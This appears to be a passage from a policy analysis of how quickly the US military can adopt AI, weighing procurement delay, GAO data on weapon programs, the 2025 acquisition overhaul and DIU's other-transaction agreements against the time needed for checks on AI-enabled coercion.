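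The Pentagon is already trying to adopt AI faster. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth directed it to become an "AI-first" institution, according to The Nation (2026). The strategy he launched that month has seven lead projects meant to bring AI into combat, intelligence and business practices within months rather than years. Inkstick quotes the Pentagon's memo: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

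A memo doesn't prove that anything will arrive sooner. The armored trucks of the Iraq war are better evidence of how much a determined defense secretary can speed up procurement, but they used existing technology, whereas no robot can yet fully replace an infantry soldier.

No order could remove every cause of delay. Steckler divides the obstacles to American military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial challenges, testing requirements, the difficulty of integrating new systems, and oversight. An order from the defense secretary can't make a drone work under jamming or create a supply of parts overnight. The secretary can shorten tests, drop reviews and shrink oversight offices, except where Congress requires them by law.

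The procurement steps that are easiest to remove by order include those in which someone checks the system, which is a problem for anyone relying on delay for protection. The remaining obstacles would keep human soldiers necessary for a while, but they wouldn't make the eventual machines any safer.

Congress could deliberately add some delay by requiring a waiting period, or its own approval, before the military fields armed systems that replace soldiers. A president couldn't lawfully waive such a rule alone unless Congress had written in an exception. The rule would also have much smaller drawbacks than slowing down everything the Pentagon buys. But lawmakers would be under great pressure to suspend it in a war, which is when Davidson and colleagues most fear a rush.

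### Late adoption may be rushed adoption

Delay could also make eventual adoption worse. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025) argues that the US government's adoption of AI "can't wait". One of the paper's risky scenarios is "rushed, late-stage" adoption, in which the government moves slowly until a crisis or a sudden change in priorities, then quickly adopts advanced AI.

Vaintrob's argument is about the whole federal government, but it also applies to weapons. An army that had used autonomous systems for ten years would have testers who knew how the systems failed, officers who had learned when to distrust them, and perhaps court rulings on their use. An army that bought them all in the first months of a war would have none of this, and the president might be claiming emergency powers at the same time.

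To prepare for a rush, Vaintrob suggests emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government on loan. That might help, but during the crisis an agency would still have to approve the experts, give them access to its systems and train its own staff to work with them.

Gradual adoption has its own dangers. Each step could remove a few people who might have refused an order, without alarming Congress enough to act. The military would also accumulate machines that a later leader could misuse or an attacker could hack. Gradual adoption is probably safer if the early systems come with good safeguards and the military learns from them. If they come with none, starting early only makes the danger arrive sooner. The likelihood of war also matters, because in a long peace a slow military gets the extra years that delay provides without ever having to rush.

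Slow buying can also hold back the government's watchdogs, which is a bigger problem for the defenders of delay. Vaintrob warns that a government far behind the private sector won't be able to respond effectively to dangers from AI. Davidson and colleagues want Congress and the executive branch to build technical expertise, and want AI companies to share their strongest systems with several independent groups so that no one has exclusive access.

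Suppose slow procurement delays the fielding of armed robots by two years. If it also leaves auditors and congressional staff without modern tools, so that they take a year longer to notice a problem and a year longer to respond, the buffer in the time-buffer formula doesn't grow. It would grow if the government bought tools for auditors quickly and machines that replace armed people slowly, but a general slowdown delays both.

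### Using the time

Someone has to use whatever time delay provides. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that preparation had to start immediately, but their recommendations were quite general. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said people still needed to find out who has legal authority over the purchase of automated military systems, and who would by default have a say in whose orders those systems follow. He also wanted people to draft specific contract terms for governments and AI companies.

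A president who feared that a rival might use AI to stage a coup could respond by putting allies in charge of AI companies and military software, which would concentrate control even more. Davidson would rather build broad agreement, especially among the institutions that check the president, that military AI should follow the law and answer to many different people. A president could still demand personal control, but would face more opposition. The agreement would need to be in place before military AI is deployed, while a president still depends on human soldiers.

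## The case that reform changes little, and the record of major weapon programs

Reformers and defenders of delay both assume that a determined government can make the Pentagon buy faster, but skeptics doubt it. After two decades of reforms, the department's largest weapon programs still take more than ten years to deliver. If the skeptics are right, the latest overhaul will disappoint its supporters, and people who worry about AI-enabled coercion have more time than Hegseth has suggested in his speeches.

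Since 1990, GAO has listed weapons buying among the federal activities most exposed to waste and mismanagement, according to its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), written for a House subcommittee in June. GAO has made hundreds of recommendations, and the Defense Department has yet to act on many of them. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Durable Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon's incentives favor continuity over experiment. She expects the current reforms to fail in the long run unless they get sustained support and structural changes.

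Neither Eaglen nor GAO welcomes the delay, and the idea that it protects anyone from coercion goes beyond what they argue. Suppose a weapon takes 11 years to reach its first units, and checks against coercion take two years to detect the weapon and three more to respond. That leaves a buffer of six years. A reform that cut the 11 years by a quarter would be a remarkable success, but it would still leave a buffer of more than three years.

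### What GAO measured in 2026

The skeptics' best evidence is the assessment that GAO published in July 2026. It covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs. Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, meaning they exceed a legal cost threshold ($1 billion for development or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars) or the defense secretary has designated them as such. Another 23 are on the middle tier, and six have not formally started. The auditors took costs and schedules mainly from the department's own program reports. They also sent 72 programs a questionnaire about schedules, development practices, software and cybersecurity, so much of the detail about how programs work comes from the program offices themselves.

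For the 75 major programs, the auditors compared the time from program start to initial operational capability.

| Status of the program | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Already operational | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Not yet operational, with a public date | 17 | 149 months expected (over 12 years) |
| No date reported, or a classified date | 15 | Not in the averages |

The 17-month gap doesn't prove that acquisition is getting slower, because quick programs finish and leave the list of unfinished ones, which therefore always contains many slow programs. GAO describes the gap as minimal. Its headline figure of just over 12 years seems to match the forecast for the 17 unfinished programs, while all 60 programs with dates average about 137 months, or 11.4 years.

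The forecast is probably too hopeful. Two programs officially delayed their operational date by more than a year in the latest assessment, down from six the year before, but eight more delayed the tests or production decisions that have to come first and left the operational date roughly where it was. The Navy, for example, has delayed the date for its new Columbia-class missile submarine by only six months, although it estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

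The average also omits six programs that are still working out new dates, most of them after long delays, as well as classified programs and the Missile Defense Agency's main system. Canceled programs never become operational, so they can't raise the average, however long they ran. The count starts when a program formally begins, which leaves out the time staff spent writing the requirement and looking for money. It stops when some units can operate the weapon, which may be years before most of the force has it.

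For weapons of this size, 11 or 12 years is more likely to be too low than too high. The assessment is much less informative about cheaper equipment because it mostly covers very expensive programs.

### Why large programs fail slowly

In April 2026 the Space Force canceled OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. The Space Force will upgrade the old system instead and can't fully use some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit. The Army has canceled the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle, after more than seven years. The Navy has cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two after more than five years, and those two are under review.

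GAO calls this pattern "failing slow" and blames the way the department commits to programs. A traditional program fixes its requirements, cost and schedule early, and managers then spend years trying to meet those targets. When the technology falls short, they usually cut the quantity, drop features or accept a late and deficient product. The companies GAO holds up as models review the case for each product at least every six months and make their largest investments only after they have a tested design with the minimum useful features.

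OCX shows how early decisions can become difficult to change. GAO found in 2019 that the program wasn't incorporating user feedback and that the list of unaddressed issues was growing, but the Space Force worked on it for another seven years.

The budget calendar makes it harder to stop a program. Once officials have secured money, they have reason to spend it quickly so that another program doesn't get it. According to GAO, the department too often judges success by the money spent rather than by what reaches the forces. The Navy exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six frigates before it had finished the ship's basic and functional design. It now plans a different frigate, its third attempt at a small surface warship.

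Delays in one program also delay others. The KC-46 tanker aircraft has fallen behind, so the Air Force has to spend heavily to keep decades-old tankers flying, which leaves less money to fix the problems with the new one.

Staff losses are a newer problem. Of 48 programs GAO examined closely, 37 reported cuts in their military, civilian or contractor staff, and most of the 37 had not been able to replace everyone. One office lost 38 percent of its core team in a year and replaced only a third of the people who left. Another said an outside hire needs eight months to a year to get through recruitment and clearance and learn the job.

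Much of this came from the department's own decisions. It approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a voluntary resignation program in the first half of 2025, and it froze civilian hiring. These cuts seem unlikely to speed up acquisition, though GAO says it is too early to know their full effect. Twelve programs reported heavier workloads, and one said that people were working through weekends to keep the cuts from causing delays.

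These causes support the skeptics' case because a new slogan doesn't remove them. But officials chose the hiring freeze and could end it, and Congress could change the budget rules.

### A fast pathway with unfinished technology

The middle tier of acquisition is the best available test of an earlier reform, since Congress and the Pentagon created it for speed and programs have used it since 2018. Its results have been mostly disappointing, mainly because 18 of its first 40 programs, by GAO's count, started with immature technology.

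GAO rates technology readiness on a scale from 1 to 9. It normally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. Middle-tier programs have generally started at around level 5 or lower, and a few at 3 or 4. Moving up even one level can take several years. A five-year limit can't change that, and it may encourage managers to cut corners as the deadline approaches. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile had "effectively zero margin left" in its schedule even after the service cut planned test flights from seven to five.

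Programs have come to use a pathway meant for quick delivery to do development work, partly because of its rules. The pathway is intended for technology mature enough to field within five years, but the rules also let programs use it to mature a capability before moving to another pathway. Program offices have few other ways to fund that work.

Some program offices don't know how much development their technologies still need. Eleven programs started without identifying which technologies they depended on. The Army chose the middle tier for the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, in 2018 but took seven years to identify the vehicle's critical technologies, several of which were immature. (The program's five-year period began only in 2021, when the Army first committed money.) On an Army air-defense program, the contractors rated some technologies as more mature than the program office did.

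A program can also finish the middle tier without fielding anything. The B-52 bomber's new engines moved from the middle tier to the traditional pathway, where they need another seven years, for a total of 14. A Navy anti-ship missile left the middle tier early because the Navy canceled it. Of the 23 middle-tier programs in the 2026 assessment, 14 had no plan to field a basic version early and improve it later.

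The F-15EX fighter did much better. It updates an aircraft that American pilots have flown since the 1970s, and all its critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it entered the pathway. It reached full-rate production within five years. Like the armored trucks of the Iraq war, it suggests that the Pentagon can move quickly when it buys something that already works.

The 11-year average is weak reassurance because it can overstate the fielding lag. The time-buffer formula measures that lag from when an AI capability first exists, whereas GAO counts from the start of the program, often before anyone has made the technology work. If an 11-year program spends its first nine years developing a robot that can patrol a street, only the last two years count as fielding lag. If the checks need five years, the buffer is minus three years.

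The checks might get an early start, since a program that large usually appears in the budget long before the robot works. Commercial AI might not allow that head start, because the technology could be ready on the day the Pentagon decides to buy it. Much of the delay in GAO's figures is time spent inventing things, so the figures are a poor guide to how long a government would take to field a product that a company already sells.

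### Why organizations absorb technology slowly

Skeptics can also argue more generally that organizations are slow to make use of new technology, whatever the rules for buying it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and institutions to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. They give the example of factory owners, who gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains took decades, because owners had to redesign their factories and reorganize the work.

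Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their claim is about the people and institutions that use AI models, so the enormous improvement in the models since they wrote doesn't refute it. Their essay is hard to apply here, though, because it explicitly excludes military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and has dynamics of its own. A commander at war may also accept risks that no hospital would.

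Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. Aircraft carriers were hard to adopt on both counts, because a navy had to pay for the ships and learn a new way to fight at sea. Old organizations with a fixed idea of their job and little habit of experimenting tend to have the most trouble adopting innovations.

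On this theory, militaries should adopt AI faster when it requires less organizational change. Drone units that replace infantry would need new doctrine, jobs and chains of command, so they should take a long time. A program that sorts surveillance video for an analyst who already sorts it by hand needs far less change. An agency that watches a thousand people could use the same kind of software to watch a million, and might hardly have to reorganize. On this reasoning, slow adoption gives the most protection against coercion that needs new armed units and the least against surveillance.

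Horowitz told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the current overhaul was "a very sensible approach", given the threat from China and the rate of technological change, and that the Pentagon deserved credit for trying to fix the core of the process. This view is compatible with believing that organizations change slowly.

### The overhaul that began in November 2025

Hegseth announced the overhaul in a speech at the National War College on 7 November 2025. Three memos accompanied the announcement, and one renamed the buying system the Warfighting Acquisition System, according to *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an analysis in a defense acquisition newsletter, counts 38 areas of reform in the accompanying strategy. Several target the causes of delay that GAO describes.

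Closing JCIDS was only part of the plan for requirements. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* also promises to move from "requirements-based" to "solutions-based" buying. Officials would describe a problem, such as finding small boats at night, and companies would propose answers and demonstrate them with models or prototypes. A successful demonstration could lead to a contract. The department also wants experiments and demonstrations to replace the formal comparison of alternatives that now comes before many programs.

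The largest organizational change is the creation of portfolio acquisition executives. Each runs a group of related programs, such as fighters or engines, and takes over from the officials who ran smaller program offices. Hegseth said that each would be "the single accountable official" (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, wants them to have more freedom to move money and give up requirements so that a system arrives on time (Marine Corps Times, *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp*, 2025). If a radar were holding up a new aircraft, the executive could deliver the aircraft with an older radar and add the new one later.

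The Pentagon also wants these leaders to be able to move money between purposes without asking Congress. It cannot give them that authority on its own, and Senate appropriators have already resisted a similar idea.

Buyers must now consider commercial products first, as far as the law allows, and program leaders must report how well they do so. The strategy justifies this on the grounds that the number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five, and that commercial companies innovate faster. It also favors wider use of other-transaction agreements.

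The strategy's most prominent promise for the middle tier is to remove "bureaucracy and reporting burden", but paperwork wasn't the main problem in GAO's account. More usefully, the department also plans to use technology maturation plans to guide middle-tier programs. It agreed with GAO's recommendation in July 2026 that programs on fast pathways should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. If it enforces that rule, fewer programs will qualify for the pathway, and those that do should finish sooner.

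Congress put some of the overhaul into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The act gives portfolio executives authority over the plans, budgets and execution of their programs, and requires them to develop products in short, repeated cycles. It also lets them change or end projects that aren't working. Other provisions make speed a legal objective of the acquisition system and encourage commercial buying. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* also lists higher thresholds for commercial purchases and new rapid fielding offices. The act goes some way toward the lasting change that Eaglen wants, because a later defense secretary can withdraw a memo but can't repeal a law.

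### What had changed by December 2026

The reorganization has moved fairly quickly. The Air Force and Space Force introduced their first seven portfolio executives early in the year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Introduce First Acquisition Portfolios in Reform Push*. By July the Air Force had placed all its program offices under 17 portfolio executives, according to DefenseScoop's *Portfolio executives describe changing roles as Air Force completes acquisition overhaul* (2026).

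Colonel John Dayton, whose Air Force portfolio covers surveillance and special operations, told reporters that he now holds about 85 percent of the available contracting authority and that contracts take weeks or months less. *From Reform To Results* (Marino, 2026), an official Army article, also describes "tangible results" from the first actions under the Army's portfolio executives.

These accounts come from people inside the services carrying out the reform. Dayton also gave some of the credit to the urgency of current military operations, so it is hard to tell how much the new structure contributed. Saving three months on a contract shortens a 132-month program by about 2 percent, so the overall timeline changes little unless many other steps are also shortened.

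Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who runs the Air Force's bomber portfolio, said a cynic might think that the service had just renamed its program executives "and called it a day", but he insisted that this was wrong. The most recent outside evidence gives some support to that cynical view. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, which GAO published on 3 December 2026 under the same main title as its June paper, compared each service's reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans made sure that portfolio managers would hear from the right people, but they fell short on iterative development and on giving those managers the power to make trade-offs, which is the main reason for having them.

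GAO attributes this partly to hesitation within the services about fully empowering the managers, and partly to the difficulty of integrating requirements, budgets and acquisition after decades of keeping them separate. The skeptics would have predicted roughly this. But the services were still finalizing their policies, and GAO was judging plans they can still change.

No one can yet judge the overhaul by how quickly weapons arrive. In June 2026 GAO said it was "too soon" to see tangible results. The July assessment relies largely on data from 2025, and nearly all the programs it covers began under the old rules. A major program that started in November 2025 and took the average 132 months would become operational in November 2036. At the pace projected for unfinished programs, it would become operational in April 2038. A middle-tier program that started on the same day should finish by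 late 2030, so the first real evidence on delivery will probably come from middle-tier programs.

Until then, the old record is mainly a warning against optimism. Earlier reforms also came with promises of speed, and the middle tier had new rules, high-level support and several years to work. Anyone who predicts that this overhaul will halve delivery times needs to explain what is different. They could reasonably point to the new law, though the staff losses count against that answer.

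### Ships, missiles and smaller things

Even if GAO's account of its 104 programs were perfect, it might not apply to AI, because large weapons are slow for reasons that often don't apply to software or small drones. A company can update a language model without a shipyard or a missile factory, for example. The first 13 follow-on ships of the Navy's newest destroyer design are 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 a year earlier. Breaking Defense lists hiring problems, supply shortages and frequent design changes among the causes. The second unit of the Army's ground-launched hypersonic missile is at least six months late because of unclear work standards on the production line.

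The sample also includes very little standalone software. Only three programs in the 2026 assessment reported using the software pathway, and two of them had switched to it after five years on the middle tier. A few thousand cheap drones would often cost too little to count as a major program. If the military is already getting AI much faster through smaller purchases, GAO's averages wouldn't reflect it.

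Some programs that look more like AI systems have also been slow. OCX was largely software. The Army's IVAS headset, which overlays digital information on a soldier's view, has been through three acquisition efforts since 2018. The Army has produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions. GAO reports that they will go into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs, except for some that may be useful for testing. The Navy started its Orca program for a large robotic submarine in 2017. The first prototype arrived in September 2025, and the Navy expects the other four in January 2027.

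## Whether other-transaction agreements and the Defense Innovation Unit shorten the path to the field

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) uses other-transaction agreements to pay companies for prototypes of commercial technology. Under these agreements, a company can start work within months. It is harder to establish how much sooner the military then uses the product, partly because the Defense Department has kept poor records of what happens after the prototype.

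### What the law allows

Congress first let the Defense Department use other transactions in 1989, when it gave temporary permission to DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. Congress later made the permission permanent and extended it to the whole department and to prototypes and production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

Two sections of federal law now contain most of the rules for other-transaction agreements. Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers basic, applied and advanced research. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes and the production that follows them.

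Besides a test model of a machine, a "prototype project" here can be a proof of concept, a business process, software that a team is developing in short cycles, or "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that millions of civilians already use could therefore qualify if the military tries it on a new kind of work.

A prototype agreement must also meet at least one of four conditions:

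- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive decides in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has done no defense work in the past year under the government's full cost accounting standards. Large companies can meet this definition. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, and it received $1.7 billion through other-transaction agreements between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. Traditional contractors can qualify for these agreements by bringing in a nontraditional partner, and Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion over the same period.

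Other-transaction agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. Officials don't have to publish a formal request for proposals or follow the standard steps for choosing a winner, and they can draft the agreement with the company. The company may not need a government-approved accounting system. The law firm PilieroMazza's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting* explains that the Bayh-Dole Act, which gives the government rights in inventions it pays for, doesn't apply either. The government and the company negotiate rights to patents, data and software instead.

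This freedom has drawbacks for the government. Some other-transaction agreements let either side withdraw on its own, a right that ordinary contracts generally give only to the government. One official who had signed a production agreement told GAO that the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract, because the company would have had to reveal more about its costs.

Some duties remain. Officials must use competition as far as practicable, and procurement ethics law still applies. Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the companies' records, with exceptions for some newcomers. More expensive agreements also need approval from more senior officials. These are the thresholds after Congress amended them in December 2024:

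| Agreement and expected cost | Written approval | Notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the director of DARPA, DIU or the Missile Defense Agency | None required |
| Prototype, over $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive, or one of the same directors | At least 30 days beforehand |
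| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official, or one of the same directors | When the official uses the authority |

Until that amendment, only an under secretary could approve most prototypes above $500 million.

Other-transaction agreements could save the most time after the prototype is finished. If the department chose the participants competitively and they completed the project successfully, it can award them a production contract or agreement without a new competition. According to GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act also allows follow-on production contracts for awards that began with a commercial solutions opening, the type of competition DIU uses.

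The Trump administration wants to use other transactions for more kinds of purchases, but the law still ties them to research and prototypes. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, presents wider authority as an option for Congress in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026).

### The Oracle protest

A 2017 DIU project shows how quickly the follow-on step can work, and how it can go wrong. The US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, wanted to transfer old software from its own servers to a commercial cloud. On 10 March, DIU posted a notice on its website asking for ideas, and it received 21 short papers in the 12 days the notice was open. Officials invited five companies to present. Four did, and officials asked two of them for full proposals. On 23 May, 74 days after the notice was posted, the Army signed a $2.4 million prototype agreement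 with one of the two, REAN Cloud, to move up to six applications.

The command was satisfied by November. On 14 November the Army told REAN that it intended to move to production, and the two sides signed a production agreement on 1 February 2018, less than 11 months after DIU's original notice. The agreement was worth up to $950 million, about 390 times the prototype's original value, and other parts of the department could also use it.

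Oracle, which had not answered the 2017 notice, protested on 20 February. Pentagon leaders soon ordered the ceiling cut to $65 million and limited the work to the Transportation Command. On 31 May GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, decided in Oracle's favor.

GAO doesn't usually hear protests over other transactions, but it does review whether an agency had the authority to use one. In *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018), GAO accepted that REAN's work was a prototype, even though Oracle called it an ordinary commercial service. Neither side could name a defense organization that had already done a similar automated transfer.

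The Army lost on the production agreement. GAO read the law as requiring the prototype agreement to provide for follow-on production, and it hadn't. The Army argued that DIU's general announcement had mentioned the possibility, but GAO decided that an announcement was not an agreement. REAN also hadn't completed its prototype. The Army had added a larger migration task to the project in August 2017, and REAN was still working on it when the Army signed the production deal. GAO recommended that the Army terminate that deal.

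Congress has since made it easier to move from prototype to production. Officials can now award follow-on production even if their request for proposals didn't mention it, and can use separate awards to do so. When companies and research bodies share an agreement as a consortium, one finished project can go into production while others continue. The company must still complete its own prototype successfully, and the department must have used competition at the start.

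The ruling is therefore weaker as a legal barrier than it was in 2018. The case's timeline still shows that a buyer with money can go from a public notice to a production agreement in under a year when the commercial product already works, although GAO recommended canceling this agreement four months later.

### From a problem to an award at DIU

DIU introduced the commercial solutions opening in 2016. The process begins with a military organization that has a problem. DIU's staff, many of whom have worked both in the military and in technology companies, try to learn what the organization needs and whether a commercial market for it exists. DIU sets no time limit for this stage, and it can be long. Officials said they had worked with companies for years to explore the options for Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to link government and commercial satellite networks.

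DIU then publishes a broad statement of the problem, usually for about 10 days. Companies answer with a paper of no more than five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides. Staff from DIU and the partner organization invite the most promising companies to pitch, ask the successful ones for full proposals and negotiate. This second part is supposed to take 60 to 90 days. The staff can choose several solutions to the same problem. The satellite project attracted 132 proposals and had produced nine agreements by September 2023.

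DIU usually takes longer than planned to award prototype agreements. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) analyzed DIU's prototype awards from fiscal years 2016 through 2023 and found that 85 percent took longer than 90 days. The average was about 172 days, so REAN's agreement was one of the quicker ones. DIU looked into the causes and kept its target, but described it as an ideal it was unlikely to reach soon.

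Six months is still short by Pentagon standards, but other-transaction agreements are not always quick. In a separate GAO study of 18 weapons efforts, awards took from about one month to 16 months. One official said companies' proposals typically arrived one to two months after the Pentagon asked for them, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Army officials said internal reviews were at least two months shorter. But negotiations can take longer when every term is negotiable, and the department's own guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster.

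### What happened to DIU's prototypes

DIU gives the company 12 to 24 months after the award to build and test its prototype, but sets no time limit for the move to production. GAO followed six of DIU's more expensive projects, which came from different technology areas and aren't representative of its work as a whole.

Harmonious Rook was the only one of these projects in DIU's AI portfolio. The Air Force and other government partners wanted to use commercial data to detect deliberate interference with satellite navigation such as GPS. DIU found that several companies that analyze commercial location data could do this, although many of them had never worked for the government. One partner told GAO that it would have struggled to choose a supplier without DIU because the industry was changing so fast. When one partner had an urgent need but no money ready, DIU paid most of the cost of that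 agreement.

By the end of September 2023, DIU and its partners had committed $8.3 million to Harmonious Rook. All four companies were due to finish by November 2024, and by then three of the four prototypes were supplying data products that supported operations in several organizations. Military users had begun to benefit from the AI without waiting for a production contract, which is possible when the product is data and the supplier needs no new factory.

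Other projects had longer gaps between the end of the prototype and production.

| Project | Prototype work finished | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Small underwater drone for the Navy | 2019 | One of two prototypes went to a production contract in 2023 |
| Cyber Threat Telemetry, which uses commercial data to track hackers | By early 2023 | Three of four had production awards by September 2024 |
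| Real-Time Information and Effects, a targeting tool that uses open-source data | 2023 | A production agreement by November 2024 |
| Blended Wing Body, a more efficient aircraft design | By 2024 | An Air Force contract for more prototyping |

The cyber project took up to three years to go from its first awards in 2021 to production. Its partner, US Cyber Command, was ready from the outset to pay for both stages. The targeting project's partner had also already included money for production in its future budget. The underwater drone took about four years just to go from a finished prototype to a production contract, longer than DIU allows for the award and the prototype together.

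### What DIU's success rate measures

DIU reports that 51 percent of its completed prototypes moved to production. That percentage counts projects rather than individual awards, and includes only projects in which at least one company had completed its work. A project that paid four companies could count as a success if one of them got a production award. DIU made 450 prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, and 62 of them, about 14 percent, led to production, but many of the prototypes weren't finished yet.

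A rate near one half may be reasonable for an office that is supposed to take risks, as DIU officials told GAO. They also pointed out that a working prototype can still fail to find long-term funding. But a production award doesn't show how many units received the product or whether they use it. DIU valued the production awards at up to $5.5 billion, which is a ceiling, not the amount spent.

When DIU announced its DIU 3.0 strategy in August 2023, it said its earlier work had had a limited effect, partly because the Defense Department was bad at buying new technology in large numbers. Under the new strategy, DIU concentrates on fewer, larger problems and puts staff inside military commands. It also began supporting Replicator, the drone initiative.

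GAO's audit, published in February 2025, found that DIU couldn't tell whether the new strategy was working. Of the five performance goals under the old strategy, only those for award time and prototype time had numerical targets and deadlines. DIU had planned to set new measures by February 2024 but still had none that September. GAO made six recommendations, including setting measurable goals and creating a process for using the results, and DIU agreed with them.

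The Defense Innovation Unit's funding grew from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024. Congress provided $589 million more for 2024 than the department requested, to help get products to the forces.

Doug Beck, the director who had introduced DIU 3.0, resigned in August 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, took over as acting director, and in January 2026 Hegseth named Owen West to the post. Having three leaders within six months probably made it harder for DIU to settle on measures and keep them long enough to see a trend.

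### More money, but mostly for prototypes

The Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through other-transaction agreements for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. *Other Transactions (OTs)*, a page by GovSpend, a company that sells procurement data, has figures into 2026.

| Fiscal year | Defense other-transaction awards |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.7 billion |
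| 2022 | $11.0 billion |
| 2023 | $15.8 billion |
| 2024 | $18.2 billion |
| 2025 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 (part of the year) | $8.9 billion |

The total for 2021 includes a large Army effort to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, so the underlying growth since then is greater than the table shows.

About 90 percent of the money GAO counted from 2021 through 2024 went to prototypes. Production agreements came to only $2 billion in 2024. The department often switches to a standard contract for production, so a prototype can reach production without being counted in that total. But the department hasn't reliably tracked these switches. For fiscal year 2023, officials reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements. GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts. Most of the others were additional prototype or production agreements.

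About half the prototype money from 2021 through 2024 went through consortia, whose managers pass it on to their members. This can make it hard to tell who did the work. GAO recommended better records of production contracts and consortium members, and the department agreed.

In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to use other transactions by default for programs on the software pathway. The order had little visible effect at first. *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), by the contracting analysis firm GovWin IQ, found that the number of new awards and changes to existing ones rose 12 percent, from 1,849 in the first three months of 2025 to 2,069 in the next three. The increase between the same quarters a year earlier was 5 percent. Army spending fell while Air Force and Navy spending rose. The firm concluded that the order "appears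 stillborn", a harsh judgment given that it had only one quarter of data from after the order.

The full-year figures look a little better for Hegseth. The department awarded 2,797 agreements for information technology, a category that includes drones and satellite communications, in fiscal year 2025, up from 2,125 two years earlier, according to GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). But spending on them was slightly lower than in 2023, so the average agreement had become smaller. Spending on AI and machine learning had also fallen from its 2023 high of $1.3 billion. Cheaper commercial products might explain some of these declines. The figures don't show a surge in AI spending through these agreements by the end of September 2025.

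### The 2025 agreements with AI companies

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, not DIU, made the best-known AI purchases of 2025. In June the office gave OpenAI a prototype other-transaction agreement worth up to $200 million. On 14 July it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other-transaction agreement. The companies were to develop ways to use their most advanced models for national security work.

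The ceilings add up to $800 million, but the office committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1 percent of that agreement's $200 million ceiling. It could pay for more work later or stop there. News reports that called these "$200 million contracts" made the initial purchases sound much larger than they were.

If all four agreements used section 4022, each was large enough to need an official's written approval but too small to require notifying Congress 30 days in advance. A single $800 million agreement would have required that notice.

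The award dates don't show how long the office spent choosing the companies, so they are of little use for comparing its speed with DIU's 172 days. They do give some indication of the delay between signing and use. When the Pentagon's chatbot platform opened, about five months after the July announcement, it offered Gemini but not ChatGPT, although OpenAI had signed its agreement first. Even for finished commercial software, the order of signing didn't determine the order in which most military users got the products.

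### How far the saving reaches

At DIU's average speed, it takes about 18 to 30 months to make an award and finish a prototype on schedule. If every award had taken 90 days, the average would have fallen by 82 days, shortening the path to a finished prototype by 9 to 15 percent. Most of the remaining time goes to building and testing, which a faster award doesn't speed up.

Skipping the second competition can save more time, but only if the money for production is available. The hypothetical drone-control program described earlier would wait at least 21 months after a successful demonstration for its first regular funding. The military service running it could hold a competition during that wait and choose a winner by the time the money arrived, so skipping the competition would save little or no time.

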